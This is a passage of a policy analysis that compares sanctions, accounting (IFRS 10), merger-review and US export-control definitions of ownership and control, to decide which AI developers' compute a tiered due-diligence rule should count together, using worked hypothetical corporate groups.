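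HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), a call for evidence from businesses and lawyers, reproduces the test from the Russia regulations. A sanctioned person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, or have the right to appoint or remove most of the board. They also meet the test if one could reasonably expect that they could, if they chose, have the company's affairs conducted as they wished "in most cases or in significant respects", by whatever means.

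The founder of Firm D, with 53 percent of the votes, would meet the first condition. P has 16 percent of the votes, but it might meet the second condition if it directed D's training under an agreement, because deciding which models an AI company trains is surely a significant respect. OFAC's test would link neither of them to D.

HM Treasury illustrates the second condition with a sanctioned founder who transfers all their shares to three associates and resigns as a director. A deed signed before the sanctions still lets the founder replace most of the board by written notice. The founder has never used this power, and the associates seem to run the company on their own. HM Treasury still treats the founder as controlling the company, because the founder could step in. The American rule is based on ownership, and the founder no longer owns any shares. This is one of the easier cases, since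 a right to replace most of the board would arguably meet the first condition too, and in other cases there is often no deed to find.

In *Hellard v Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), an English High Court case that HM Treasury discusses, Deputy Judge Nicholas Thompsell sorted control into four types. A person may have a legal right to control a company now, or may be "calling the shots" without one. A person may also have the legal means to obtain control later. In the fourth type, a court sees no sign that the person exercises control but has good reason to believe that they could if they wished. This type is the hardest to prove, because the person's conduct provides no evidence of it. If D relied on P for all its chips and most of its funding, D's founder would probably train whatever model P asked for. But if P had never asked, a provider would find no instruction, contract or vote showing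 P's control.

Companies and their lawyers told HM Treasury that the words "if P chose to" were the hardest part of the test to apply. OFSI's *Ownership and control* summarises the 42 responses to the call for evidence. Respondents most often met this kind of control in Russian cases and in those involving trusts, politically connected people or companies with links to a state. Judging control on limited information raised their costs, because they had to pay for legal advice and delay decisions. Some found that legal concepts helped them understand control but were not always reliable for applying the test.

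British firms can face penalties even if they had no reason to suspect a breach, and HM Treasury suspects this leads some to turn away customers they cannot assess. A compute provider under the same liability would have the same incentive, unless doubtful cases led only to a closer check.

The EU, like the UK, tests for control as well as ownership, but its ownership threshold is 50 percent or more. The British government is considering the same threshold and whether to add up different owners' stakes. If it adopts both changes, the British and American ownership tests would produce the same result in most cases, and the control test would be the main remaining difference.

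### Whose stakes would a compute rule add?

OFAC and OFSI's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) describes how both countries list the people and companies whose assets they freeze, so a bank knows whose stakes to add up. A compute rule has no such list, so someone must first decide which owners' stakes to add together. If a regulator added the stakes of every owner, each firm's total would be 100 percent and the test would link all firms.

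The simplest approach is to group one company at a time with the firms it owns. Starting from P, the test links A, B and C but not D, because P owns only 30 percent of D. The group's total therefore stays at 9 × 10^25 operations, and the group does not get the full check.

If C then buys 20 percent of D from the small funds, its stake counts in full because C already belongs to P's group. The group now owns 30 + 20 = 50 percent of D, so D joins it and the group's total rises to 1.2 × 10^26. Multiplying stakes along the chain would give P only 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 42 percent of D and leave D out. Adding stakes is useful because it prevents a company from avoiding the test by splitting a half share of a developer into several stakes, each too small to count.

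But the provider has to start from P, which may not be its customer. Under the sanctions rule, restrictions pass from an owner down to the firms it owns, not up to a listed company's own parent or across to its sister firms. A provider that started from A, which signed the contract, would find no links, because A owns no part of B, C or D. It would have to trace A's owners up to P and then work back down through everything P owns. As Morrison Foerster describes, the US remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it doesn't need a list of named companies. But someone still has to identify that parent.

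The test is harder to apply when investors do not belong to a single group. Suppose three funds each own 20 percent of X and 20 percent of Y, the two competing developers from the previous section, which use 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. No fund reaches 50 percent, so X and Y count separately. If a regulator treated the funds as one group, that group would own 60 percent of each developer, and X and Y would count as one customer using 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

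The funds' stakes should be added together only if the funds act together. If one manager runs all three, counting them separately misses a link between the developers. If they are rivals that happened to invest in the same fast-growing companies, adding their stakes counts two developers as one customer even though nobody directs them jointly. Sanctions authorities can ignore this difference because they have already judged each owner on their list to be a threat.

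A regulator could limit the sum to owners who have agreed to vote together or who have the same manager. New York's RAISE Act similarly counts people "acting in concert" as one person. But providers would then have to find agreements that the owners may have kept private, a difficulty British firms also have with control. The regulator could instead publish its own list of investors to count together, much as BIS can list individual firms below its threshold. Providers could check against that list, but the regulator would have to investigate each group before listing it and keep up with funds that open and close every year.

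### Equal joint ventures

Two companies that want to share the cost of a large model may set up a joint venture and each own half of it. Whether a rule's threshold is "50 percent or more" or "more than 50 percent" determines how it applies to these ventures.

Suppose P and a rival company, Q, each own half of a joint venture, J. P's group uses 9 × 10^25 operations a year, Q uses 8 × 10^25 and J uses 3 × 10^25. Under the American wording, J belongs to both parents. P's total is 1.2 × 10^26 and Q's is 1.1 × 10^26, so both face the full check. Under the British wording, J belongs to neither, so all three count separately. Each is below 10^26, and none faces the full check.

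A "more than 50 percent" threshold therefore leaves a gap that large developers could use without hiding anything. Each could buy just under the limit in its own name, and their venture J could buy just under it as well. A "50 percent or more" threshold closes that gap but counts J's operations twice. This does no harm when the purpose is to decide whom to check, but a regulator that added up the groups' totals to estimate the whole industry's compute use would get too high a figure.

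However, the American wording should not extend to merging the parents with each other. If the provider merged P with Q because they share J, two rivals would count as one customer with 2 × 10^26 operations. Keeping a separate total for each parent avoids this, as it did for the funds in the previous section.

Splitting J's operations in proportion to ownership would avoid both the gap and the double counting. Each parent's total would include 1.5 × 10^25 of J's operations, putting P at 1.05 × 10^26 and Q at 9.5 × 10^25. Only P would face the full check, although P and Q have identical rights over J. Worse, if P and Q trained one model in J, each parent's total would include only half of the operations used to train it.

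A stake of exactly half is also easy to change. If P sold Q a single share in J, P would fall below 50 percent and J would count only toward Q's total. P could still supply J's engineers and choose its models under the joint venture agreement. With three equal parents, J would count toward none of their totals under either wording, unless a rule added their stakes because they run J together.

BIS ran into the same problem with the Affiliates Rule, which covered a joint venture even when a listed company owned only half of it and an unlisted American partner owned the rest. The bureau issued a temporary licence of about two months for exports to such ventures, including those whose unlisted partner had its headquarters in certain allied countries. An exporter could use the licence only if listed entities owned less than half of the unlisted partner.

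## Accounting control and the consolidated group

A company that controls other companies usually has to publish consolidated accounts, which treat them all as one business. Listed companies in the EU, the UK and many other countries determine control using IFRS 10, a standard that the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued in May 2011. Unlike the 25 and 50 percent tests, its control test has no ownership threshold.

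### The three parts of control

Under the IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), an investor controls a company only if it has power over the company, is exposed to returns that vary with the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns.

Power means rights that let the investor direct the company's "relevant activities", the ones that significantly affect its returns. The IASB's examples include buying and selling goods, raising money, and researching and developing new products. Training a model is research and development, so it would be a relevant activity for most AI developers.

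An investor can have power without using it. IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) describes a company in which one investor holds 70 percent of the votes but never uses them, while another holds 30 percent and always votes. The 70 percent holder still has power, as P does over A in the earlier example.

Returns include fees, tax benefits, cost savings from combining operations and access to proprietary knowledge, as well as dividends and a rising share price. An investor that uses a developer's models in its own products may therefore have returns from the developer even if the developer never makes a profit.

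The third condition excludes agents, who make decisions mainly for someone else's benefit. Suppose a manager runs a fund for many investors, owns 20 percent of it and earns a share of its profits. If the investors could dismiss the manager only for breach of contract, the manager might control the fund. But if an independent board reappoints the manager every year and could easily find a replacement, the manager is an agent and does not control the fund.

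Two investors sometimes direct different parts of a company. In one of the IASB's examples, one investor develops a medical product and gets it approved, and the other then makes and sells it. The investor whose activity has the greater effect on the company's returns has power over the whole company. The IASB chose this approach partly because a firm could otherwise avoid consolidation by handing a few decisions to someone else. It did not prescribe a method for deciding which activity affects returns most.

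The same question decides who controls Firm D. Its founder has 53 percent of the votes, which would normally give the founder control. But a majority holder has no power if someone else, who is not its agent, has the right to direct the relevant activities. The agreement in the earlier example gives P that right over D's training. If training affects D's returns more than anything else, P has power over D with only 16 percent of the votes. P also has 30 percent of the economic rights, so it probably meets the other two conditions. D's operations would then bring the group's total to 1.2 × 10^26, whereas the 50 percent test left D out.

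The answer could change as D grows. Training probably matters most to a developer with nothing to sell yet, but pricing and sales contracts might matter more once it has an established product. P could then lose control of D in the accounting sense and still direct every training run. A compute rule could avoid this by replacing "relevant activities" with a short list of decisions, such as which models to train, how much compute to give them and when to release them.

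### When a minority of the votes is enough

An investor with less than half the votes has power if it can, in practice, direct the relevant activities on its own. The IASB illustrates this with several hypothetical companies.

In the clearest case, an investor holds 48 percent of the votes. Thousands of other shareholders hold the rest, none with more than 1 percent, and they have no arrangement to consult each other. These facts alone are enough to conclude that the investor has power.

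In one example, one investor holds 45 percent of the votes, two others hold 26 percent each, and three more hold 1 percent each. The 45 percent holder does not have power, because the two 26 percent holders can block it by cooperating.

A third company has an investor with 35 percent, three shareholders with 5 percent each, and many others with no more than 1 percent each. At recent meetings, shareholders cast 75 percent of all the votes, so a majority required more than 37.5 percent. The investor falls just short of that and doesn't have power, even if it has always got its way, because it needed other shareholders to vote with it. In general, a holder can win a vote alone if turnout, including its own votes, is less than twice its share. That means turnout below 70 percent for the 35 percent holder and below 96 percent for the 48 percent holder.

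Voting shares alone do not always show whether an investor controls a company. If an investor has 45 percent of the votes and eleven others have 5 percent each, the IASB requires it to look for more evidence. The strongest evidence is practical influence, such as being able to choose the company's senior managers without a contractual right to do so, or to dominate nominations to its board. The company's reliance on the investor for money, technology or staff counts for less. If an investor has 40 percent, twelve others have 5 percent each, and a shareholder agreement lets the largest investor appoint and remove the managers, that right gives it power even if it has never used the right.

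If the evidence is still unclear, the investor does not control the company. The IASB did not want accountants to presume that the largest shareholder is in control.

Some commenters on the draft standard thought an investor should not count as controlling a company without a majority of the votes or a contractual right to direct it. They objected to a definition of power that depends on other shareholders staying inactive, since those shareholders could start voting at any time. The IASB replied that a test based only on legal rights would let investors avoid consolidating companies they control in practice. It also rejected a line at 50 percent of the votes because shareholders' legal rights differ between countries. Other commenters feared that holders of 10 or 15 percent would have to consolidate companies whose other owners seldom vote, and the board said it did not intend this.

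### How often a large minority holder decides the vote

Voting theory gives a rough measure of the power of a minority stake. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on a model in which shareholders join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The shareholder whose votes take the total past half is pivotal. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that shareholder is pivotal.

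Suppose one investor holds a share *w* of the votes, less than half, and a very large number of tiny holders have the rest. Let *x* be the fraction of the tiny holders who join before the investor. The investor is equally likely to join at any point, so *x* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The supporters have *x*(1 − *w*) of the votes just before the investor joins and *x*(1 − *w*) + *w* just after. The investor is pivotal if

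*x*(1 − *w*) ≤ 1/2 < *x*(1 − *w*) + *w*

Solving for *x* gives

(1/2 − *w*)/(1 − *w*) < *x* ≤ (1/2)/(1 − *w*)

The investor's index is the length of this range, *w*/(1 − *w*). It is 0.33 for a 25 percent stake, 0.67 for a 40 percent stake and 0.92 for a 48 percent stake.

The formula assumes that everyone votes, that a simple majority decides, that the other holders are all tiny and have no agreement among themselves, and that every level of support among them is equally likely. Lower turnout makes the investor more powerful. Organised opposition weakens the investor, and if all the other shareholders voted together against the 48 percent holder, it would lose every vote. If each tiny holder instead voted by coin toss, they would split almost evenly, and a stake far below 25 percent would decide nearly every vote.

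The table gives the largest holder's index in each of the IASB's examples. Where some of the other holders are not tiny, the figure comes from counting the orders directly instead of using the formula.

| Largest holder | Other holders | Index of the largest holder | Power under IFRS 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands, none above 1% | 0.92 | Yes |
| 45% | Eleven with 5% each | 0.75 | Unclear from votes alone |
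| 45% | Two with 26% each, three with 1% each | 0.33 | No |
| 40% | Twelve with 5% each | 0.62 | Unclear from votes alone; yes with the right to appoint managers |
| 35% | Three with 5% each, the rest no more than 1%; only 75% of votes cast | 0.83 | No |

In the third row, the 45 percent holder has the same index as each 26 percent holder, because any two of the three make a majority. By this measure, the 45 percent holder is no more powerful than a 25 percent holder whose fellow shareholders are all tiny.

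The index and IFRS 10 differ in the last row. The 35 percent holder is pivotal in five out of six orders, but it does not have power in the IASB's sense because the other voters could still defeat it with 40 percent against 35. A provider that wanted to know who could start or stop a training run would still have reason to worry about this investor, since managers will seldom want to cross someone whose vote usually decides the outcome. But a rule based on the index would still need a cut-off, as well as a full list of shareholders.

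In *Corporate Control Around the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019) traced the controlling shareholders of 42,720 listed firms in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012. They classed a firm as controlled if one shareholder had more than 20 percent of the votes, and used the index as an alternative measure. In 2012, more than 53 percent of listed firms had no shareholder above 20 percent. Over the whole period, though, more than 80 percent of the firms without a controlling shareholder had at least one holder of more than 5 percent, so companies whose other owners are all tiny are less common than the formula might suggest.

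Controlled firms were most common in countries whose law derives from French civil law and least common in common-law countries such as the United States and the UK. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998), an earlier study of large companies in 27 wealthy economies, found that families or the state controlled most of them, except where the law protected shareholders very well. The controlling shareholders typically had power well beyond their share of the profits, as D's founder does.

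The work behind these figures matters to compute providers too. A commercial ownership database did not identify the ultimate controlling shareholders of more than 10,000 listed firms, so Aminadav and Papaioannou had to gather information on nearly 7,000 unlisted firms to find them. They also grouped 63,839 individual shareholders into 20,334 families and added up relatives' votes, assuming that families usually vote together. They accepted that this would sometimes combine the votes of relatives in dispute. They were studying listed companies, which disclose far more about their owners than a private AI developer does.

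### Rights that count toward control

Shares are only one source of power under IFRS 10, so an accountant also has to look at contracts, vetoes and options. A right counts only if it is substantive, meaning its holder could use it in practice when the company has to make a decision. A right to replace the managers might not be substantive if nobody else could do their job, or if using it would trigger a large penalty.

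Protective rights, which guard an investor or lender against fundamental changes or exceptional events without letting it run the company, do not count toward control. The IASB's examples include a lender's right to seize assets after a missed repayment and a minority shareholder's veto over unusually large capital spending. A cloud company therefore does not control a developer merely because it has lent the developer money and can take back chips on default. If the developer breaches its loan terms and the lender gains a say over its spending, the accountants must assess control again.

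A veto over ordinary decisions, however, can prevent a majority owner from having accounting control. Suppose a founder has 60 percent of the votes in a developer, but an outside investor can block its yearly compute budget. If the veto is substantive, the founder cannot direct the main activities alone, and the accountants may conclude that nobody controls the developer. A group that wanted to stay below a compute threshold could arrange such a veto with a friendly investor.

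Options and convertible loans can give an investor power before it uses them to acquire votes. In one of the IASB's examples, three investors each have a third of the votes, and one also holds debt that it can convert into enough shares to reach 60 percent. That investor already has power because, although converting would cost it slightly more than the shares are worth, it would gain in other ways, as its business is closely related to the company's. An option doesn't count if its price is so high that its holder is unlikely ever to use it.

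The timing of a share purchase also affects who has power. Suppose shareholders need 30 days' notice to call a meeting. An investor that has agreed to buy a majority stake in 25 days already has power, because the present owners can't hold a meeting to change anything before the sale goes through. If the sale is six months away, the present owners still have power.

Suppose P held an option to buy the founder's 10 shares in D at an attractive price, and those shares kept their ten votes each after the sale. Exercising the option would give P 130 of the 190 votes, or 68 percent. Under IFRS 10, P would probably control D even before exercising it. Under the 50 percent ownership test, P would not be linked to D even after exercising it, because it would own only 40 percent of the shares.

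IFRS 10 also covers people and firms that act for an investor without any formal agreement, whom the IASB calls "de facto agents". A likely candidate is a shareholder that received its stake as a gift or loan from the investor, or one that cannot finance itself without the investor's support. If the investor can direct such a shareholder, it counts that shareholder's votes with its own. A compute rule could use the same test to decide whose stakes to add up, so three funds' stakes would count together only if one investor directed all three.

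Economic dependence alone does not give an investor power. If D merely relied on P for its chips, P would not control D under IFRS 10, though it might under the British sanctions test.

### The American rules and significant influence

American companies follow standards from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which worked with the IASB on consolidation from October 2009. According to the IASB, the FASB decided in January 2011 to leave the American rules largely unchanged.

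Under those rules, an investor with more than half the votes in an ordinary company consolidates it, unless something prevents the investor from using its majority, such as bankruptcy or another shareholder's right to take part in ordinary business decisions. A large minority stake does not give control merely because the other owners seldom vote. Separate rules cover "variable interest entities", which someone may control through contracts or other arrangements instead of votes.

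The 48 percent investor in the IASB's example would therefore consolidate the company under IFRS 10 but generally not under the American voting rules. If a regulator told providers to count every firm a customer consolidates, two groups with identical shareholdings could fall into different due diligence tiers because one reports under IFRS and the other under American rules.

Both sets of standards have a weaker category, significant influence, for investors that can take part in a company's policy decisions but not control them. They presume that an investor has significant influence if it holds 20 percent or more of the votes, though the investor can rebut this. An investor below 20 percent can also have it through a board seat, shared managers, large transactions with the company or technology that the company depends on. An investor with significant influence reports its share of the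 company's profit or loss, usually on a single line, instead of consolidating the company.

P has only 16 percent of D's votes, so the presumption would not apply, but an agreement under which P's engineers ran D's training would almost certainly give P significant influence. Significant influence would be a poor basis for counting firms together, because up to five investors can each hold 20 percent of the same company, which would bring back the overlapping groups of the 25 percent test. It is more useful as a reason for a provider to ask questions. The notes to a large listed company's accounts usually name the most important firms it has significant influence over, so a provider can use them as a short list of firms whose training agreements it may want to read.

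### Using the accounting group to count compute

The main argument for borrowing the control test is that it addresses nearly the same question as a compute rule. An accountant applying IFRS 10 must determine who directs a company's main activities, and can consider contracts, options or a founder's special shares. Like the 50 percent test, the control test follows control down a chain of companies without multiplying percentages, but it also treats a 48 percent shareholder as controlling a company when thousands of small shareholders own the rest.

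The accounting test also normally gives each company no more than one parent at each level. The IASB notes that many parties can share in a company's returns but only one can control it. So the fund that owns a quarter of both X and Y could link them under the 25 percent test, but under the accounting test it would do so only if it had power over both. Following the chain of parents to the top puts each company in a single group, so its compute counts once.

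Consolidation rules also cover how to combine the group's figures. A parent includes all of a subsidiary's income and expenses, not just the share it owns, and shows the outside owners' interest separately. Under the same rule, all of C's 3 × 10^25 operations would count toward P's total, although P owns only 60 percent of C. Consolidated accounts also leave out sales between members of the group. If A rented chips and resold some of the chip time to B, a provider that followed this practice would count those operations once. A subsidiary's figures count from the day the parent gains control until the day it loses control, which would settle how to treat a developer that changes hands halfway through the year.

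To prepare its accounts, a large company already has to work out which firms it controls, and its auditors check the result. A practice guide, *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2013), notes that a companion standard, IFRS 12, requires companies to disclose the judgements behind their conclusions on control. A customer could therefore list its subsidiaries for a compute provider with little extra work, and would find it awkward to give the provider a different list from the one it gave its auditors.

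If P and Q each own half of a joint venture J and must agree on every important decision, neither controls J, so neither consolidates it. The British "more than 50 percent" wording leaves the same gap. The IASB gives a similar example in which five owners each hold 20 percent and any four must agree on a decision. A compute rule would need an extra clause that counts a jointly controlled firm toward each party whose consent the firm needs.

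The test also relies heavily on judgement. The IASB concluded in its *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 10, IFRS 11 and IFRS 12* (2022) that the standard was working as intended, and found no problem that it ranked as a high or medium priority. But some of the people it consulted said that the same information could support several conclusions about control. An accountant can explain a close call in the notes to the accounts, but a provider has to put the customer in one tier or another, and may have less information than the customer's own accountants.

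IFRS 10 also tends to miss links in unclear cases, because an investor that is unsure whether it has power over a company leaves that company out of its consolidated group. The Affiliates Rule resolved doubts about a buyer's ownership the other way. A compute rule could adopt that presumption while using the accounting definition of control, so that firms with strong signs of common control counted as one customer until they showed otherwise.

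Companies have had reasons to keep firms out of their accounts before. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, investors learned how much risk banks carried from off-balance-sheet vehicles. The IASB avoided numerical thresholds in IFRS 10 partly because companies had arranged their affairs to get the result they wanted under the old ones. A compute threshold would give AI developers a new reason to leave firms out, and one their auditors are not looking for, because auditors focus on errors large enough to mislead investors. By the estimate mentioned earlier, GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, which would be trivial in the accounts of a company with $100 billion in annual revenue. Such a company's accounts could omit a small subsidiary that uses a great deal of compute and still not be misleading.

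Published accounts also arrive late. If a listed company buys a developer in January, the developer may not appear in the company's annual accounts until the following spring, and a training run can take only a few weeks. IFRS 10 requires the parent to reassess control whenever the facts change, so the parent should know which firms it controls well before the public does. A provider could ask a customer signing a large contract for an up-to-date list of controlled firms and require it to report changes.

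Private firms may have no published accounts to check such a list against, since private companies in the United States, for example, generally don't have to publish any. Under IFRS 10, a parent in the middle of a group can skip consolidated accounts if a parent above it publishes them and some other conditions hold. A provider that starts from a subsidiary may therefore have to go up several levels before it finds accounts that cover the whole group.

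Consolidated accounts can also leave out companies that investment funds control. When private equity firms asked in 2002 not to have to consolidate such companies, the IASB refused because it saw no good reason to treat them differently from other owners. It changed its position in October 2012. Funds that invest only for income or capital gains, and that judge their investments by market value, now report the value of most of the companies they control instead of consolidating them. A fund could own 60 percent of both X and Y, choose both boards and still publish accounts that treat them as two investments. An investor that also wants the companies' technology cannot use the exemption, so a chipmaker or cloud company with rights to a developer's models would not qualify. A compute rule can avoid the problem by asking customers which firms they and their owners control, rather than which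 firms are consolidated in the accounts.

A similar gap exists when one person owns several firms directly, without a holding company. IFRS 10 requires companies and other organisations to consolidate their subsidiaries' accounts with their own, but individuals do not publish consolidated accounts. If a founder owned A and B this way, no set of accounts would combine them, although the 25 percent test would link them.

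The returns requirement leaves out some owners who have power. Suppose a trust appoints most of the directors of both X and Y but has no claim on their profits, assets or technology. The trust could tell both companies what to train, and their combined 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be over the threshold. Under IFRS 10, however, the trust controls neither company. The IASB stated explicitly that an investor without any exposure to variable returns cannot benefit from its power and therefore does not have control. Returns can take many forms, so a foundation that used the companies' research in its own work might meet the condition, but a trust that existed only to oversee their safety would find it harder to do so.

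The returns requirement makes sense in accounts, because readers want to know whose profits and debts they are looking at. It is unnecessary in a compute rule, because a trust that directs two training runs is just as able to combine them if it earns nothing from them. But the requirement also helps to exclude agents. A contractor that runs training jobs for ten unrelated clients has some power over each job, so without a rule about agents the ten clients might count as one customer. It would be better to drop the returns requirement and keep the IASB's treatment of delegated power, under which an agent's decisions count as the principal's. The contractor's decisions would then count as its clients', because each client could dismiss the contractor. The trust would count as the controller of X and Y, provided that no one else could overrule or replace it.

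## The "ultimate parent" test in the US rule on remote access to chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. It uses the ultimate parent to decide which country a compute customer belongs to, whereas accountants use it to decide which firms belong in one set of accounts.

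### From buying chips to renting them

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips to such companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this applies wherever the company itself is located. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The cloud-access bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

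The new rule narrows the 2009 position without reversing it. BIS still controls the chips, but whether their sale needs a licence now depends on who will rent them. If a data centre that already has the chips later begins serving covered companies on a large scale, its owner or operator may also need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small American content does not apply.

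Suppose a data centre rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore company with no foreign owners, and a Chinese company then buys that customer. The customer would now have a Chinese ultimate parent, so on a natural reading of the rule the data centre would need a licence, even though the chips and the contract were the same. An operator therefore has to keep checking who owns its customers after they sign up.

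The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the covered use, which export regulations define to include awareness that the use is highly probable. The government can infer that awareness if someone ignored known facts or deliberately avoided finding out, so a supplier that never asked who owned a suspicious customer could not rely on its ignorance. This standard is still less strict than the suspended Affiliates Rule, under which an exporter who knew of a listed owner but couldn't find out the size of its stake had to treat the stake as large enough for the rule to apply.

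BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which a provider can seldom see. A social media company could rent 1,000 chips to recommend videos and use some of them to train a language model.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

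### How many chips reach the threshold

The rule's threshold is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about

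990 × 16 = 15,840

Each H100 is rated at 15,840, so a data centre can provide at most 757 of them to covered companies without crossing the threshold of 12,000,000. That is about 95 servers of eight chips each. Newer chips have higher ratings, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

To compare this with the tier rule in the earlier examples, which uses operations per year, divide 12,000,000 by 16 bits. The result is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, that makes

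7.5 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25

operations at most, about a quarter of the 10^26 line. Real training runs do not reach a chip's rated speed, so the actual figure would be lower.

TPP measures how much computing power a customer has, whereas the tier rule measures how much it uses. A covered company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold but can perform up to 2.2 × 10^25 operations. One that rents 2,000 H100s for a single week is far above the threshold but can perform only 1.2 × 10^24. With a capacity threshold, a provider knows when it signs the contract whether the customer will cross it, but a customer can do a great deal of training by using a modest number of chips for a long time.

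The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s in each of five unlinked data centres, run by five different operators, none of the five needs a licence, although together the chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a year. Splitting one training run among them would be awkward, but the developer could still train five smaller models, or train one model in stages and copy its weights from each site to the next.

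### Which company is the ultimate parent

BIS's introduction to the rule repeatedly uses the phrase "ultimate parent" without giving a percentage or a test of control. Neither Wiley nor Morrison Foerster gives one in describing the licence requirement. The rule also amends part 772 of the export regulations, which contains BIS's definitions, and a definition there would settle what the phrase means. Without one, it could mean the owner of at least half the shares, the holder of most of the votes or the parent that consolidates the accounts.

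The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the phrase "ultimate parent" for chip sales since 2023. Its *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, also used the phrase for cloud customers. That rule warned providers about helping to train certain powerful models for an entity if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in particular countries. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

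The missing definition hardly matters for most customers. If a Chinese company owns all of a Malaysian subsidiary, it is the ultimate parent under any of these tests. The definition matters for joint ventures, companies whose founders hold special voting shares, and companies with several large investors.

The word "headquartered" could also cause trouble, because many large Chinese technology groups have a parent holding company registered in the Cayman Islands but managers and staff in China. The rule covers the whole group if the parent is headquartered where its managers work, but not if it is headquartered at its registered address, because the Cayman Islands are not under an arms embargo. The first reading fits the rule's purpose much better, but it is harder to apply to a company whose founders have moved to Singapore and left most of their engineers in Beijing.

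BIS also uses the phrase "ultimate parent" to exempt American companies from another part of the rule. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass the chips on. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the companies file monthly reports. A broad definition of "ultimate parent" would therefore extend both the restriction and the exemption. If an American company and a Chinese company each owned half of a Malaysian data centre business, a "50 percent or more" test would give it an ultimate parent in both countries.

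### The definition in merger review

US merger law precisely defines nearly the same phrase. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government in advance, and the Federal Trade Commission's rules on these notices (section 801.1 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations) define an "ultimate parent entity" as an entity that no other entity controls. Controlling a corporation means holding 50 percent or more of its voting securities or having a contractual power to appoint at least half of its directors. Controlling a partnership or other unincorporated firm means having a right to at least half of its profits, or to at least half of its assets if it dissolves.

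The Commission uses this definition to add up a group's size. For many deals, the duty to notify depends partly on each side's sales or assets, including those of its ultimate parent and everything that parent controls. A compute tier rule would require a very similar calculation, but with operations instead of sales.

In the running example, P controls A, B and C, so the four firms form one group. D belongs to its founder's group, because the founder has 53 percent of the votes and the Commission measures voting securities by votes for directors. P's agreement to direct D's training doesn't bring D into P's group, because it gives P no right to appoint directors, so the total for P's group stays at 9 × 10^25 operations. As under the 50 percent test, control passes down one company at a time, so the founder with three successive 60 percent stakes is the ultimate parent of the AI developer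 at the bottom.

An equal joint venture has two ultimate parents under the merger rules and counts in full toward both. An investment fund is usually its own ultimate parent, because no investor has a right to half of its profits. Two funds with the same manager therefore normally count as separate groups, even if the manager makes every decision for both.

The merger rules also let a natural person be an ultimate parent, but BIS's introduction refers in several places to an "ultimate parent company". A Singapore developer owned entirely and directly by a person living in Shanghai would have a Chinese ultimate parent under the merger definition, provided a person's home counts as a headquarters. Under BIS's wording, the developer might have no parent company, and then only its own headquarters in Singapore would matter.

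### When nobody holds a majority

Suppose a Singapore developer rents 1,000 H100s, and a Chinese company owns 45 percent of its shares, each with one vote. Thousands of small investors own the rest, so the Chinese company could win any vote with turnout below 90 percent. But under the merger definition, the developer is its own ultimate parent, so its data centre needs no licence. Under the accounting definition of control, the Chinese company would probably be the parent, and the data centre would need a licence.

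If two unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30 percent of a firm, neither would be a parent under either definition, unless one could direct the other's votes. Adding their stakes together, as the Affiliates Rule does, would give 60 percent, but the phrase "ultimate parent" implies a single company at the top of the ownership chain.

BIS also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. This is much broader than the test that triggers the licence requirement. Read literally, "any" ownership includes a single share and "persons" includes individuals, so a provider would have to look for small Chinese stakes in its customers, most of which would not trigger the requirement.

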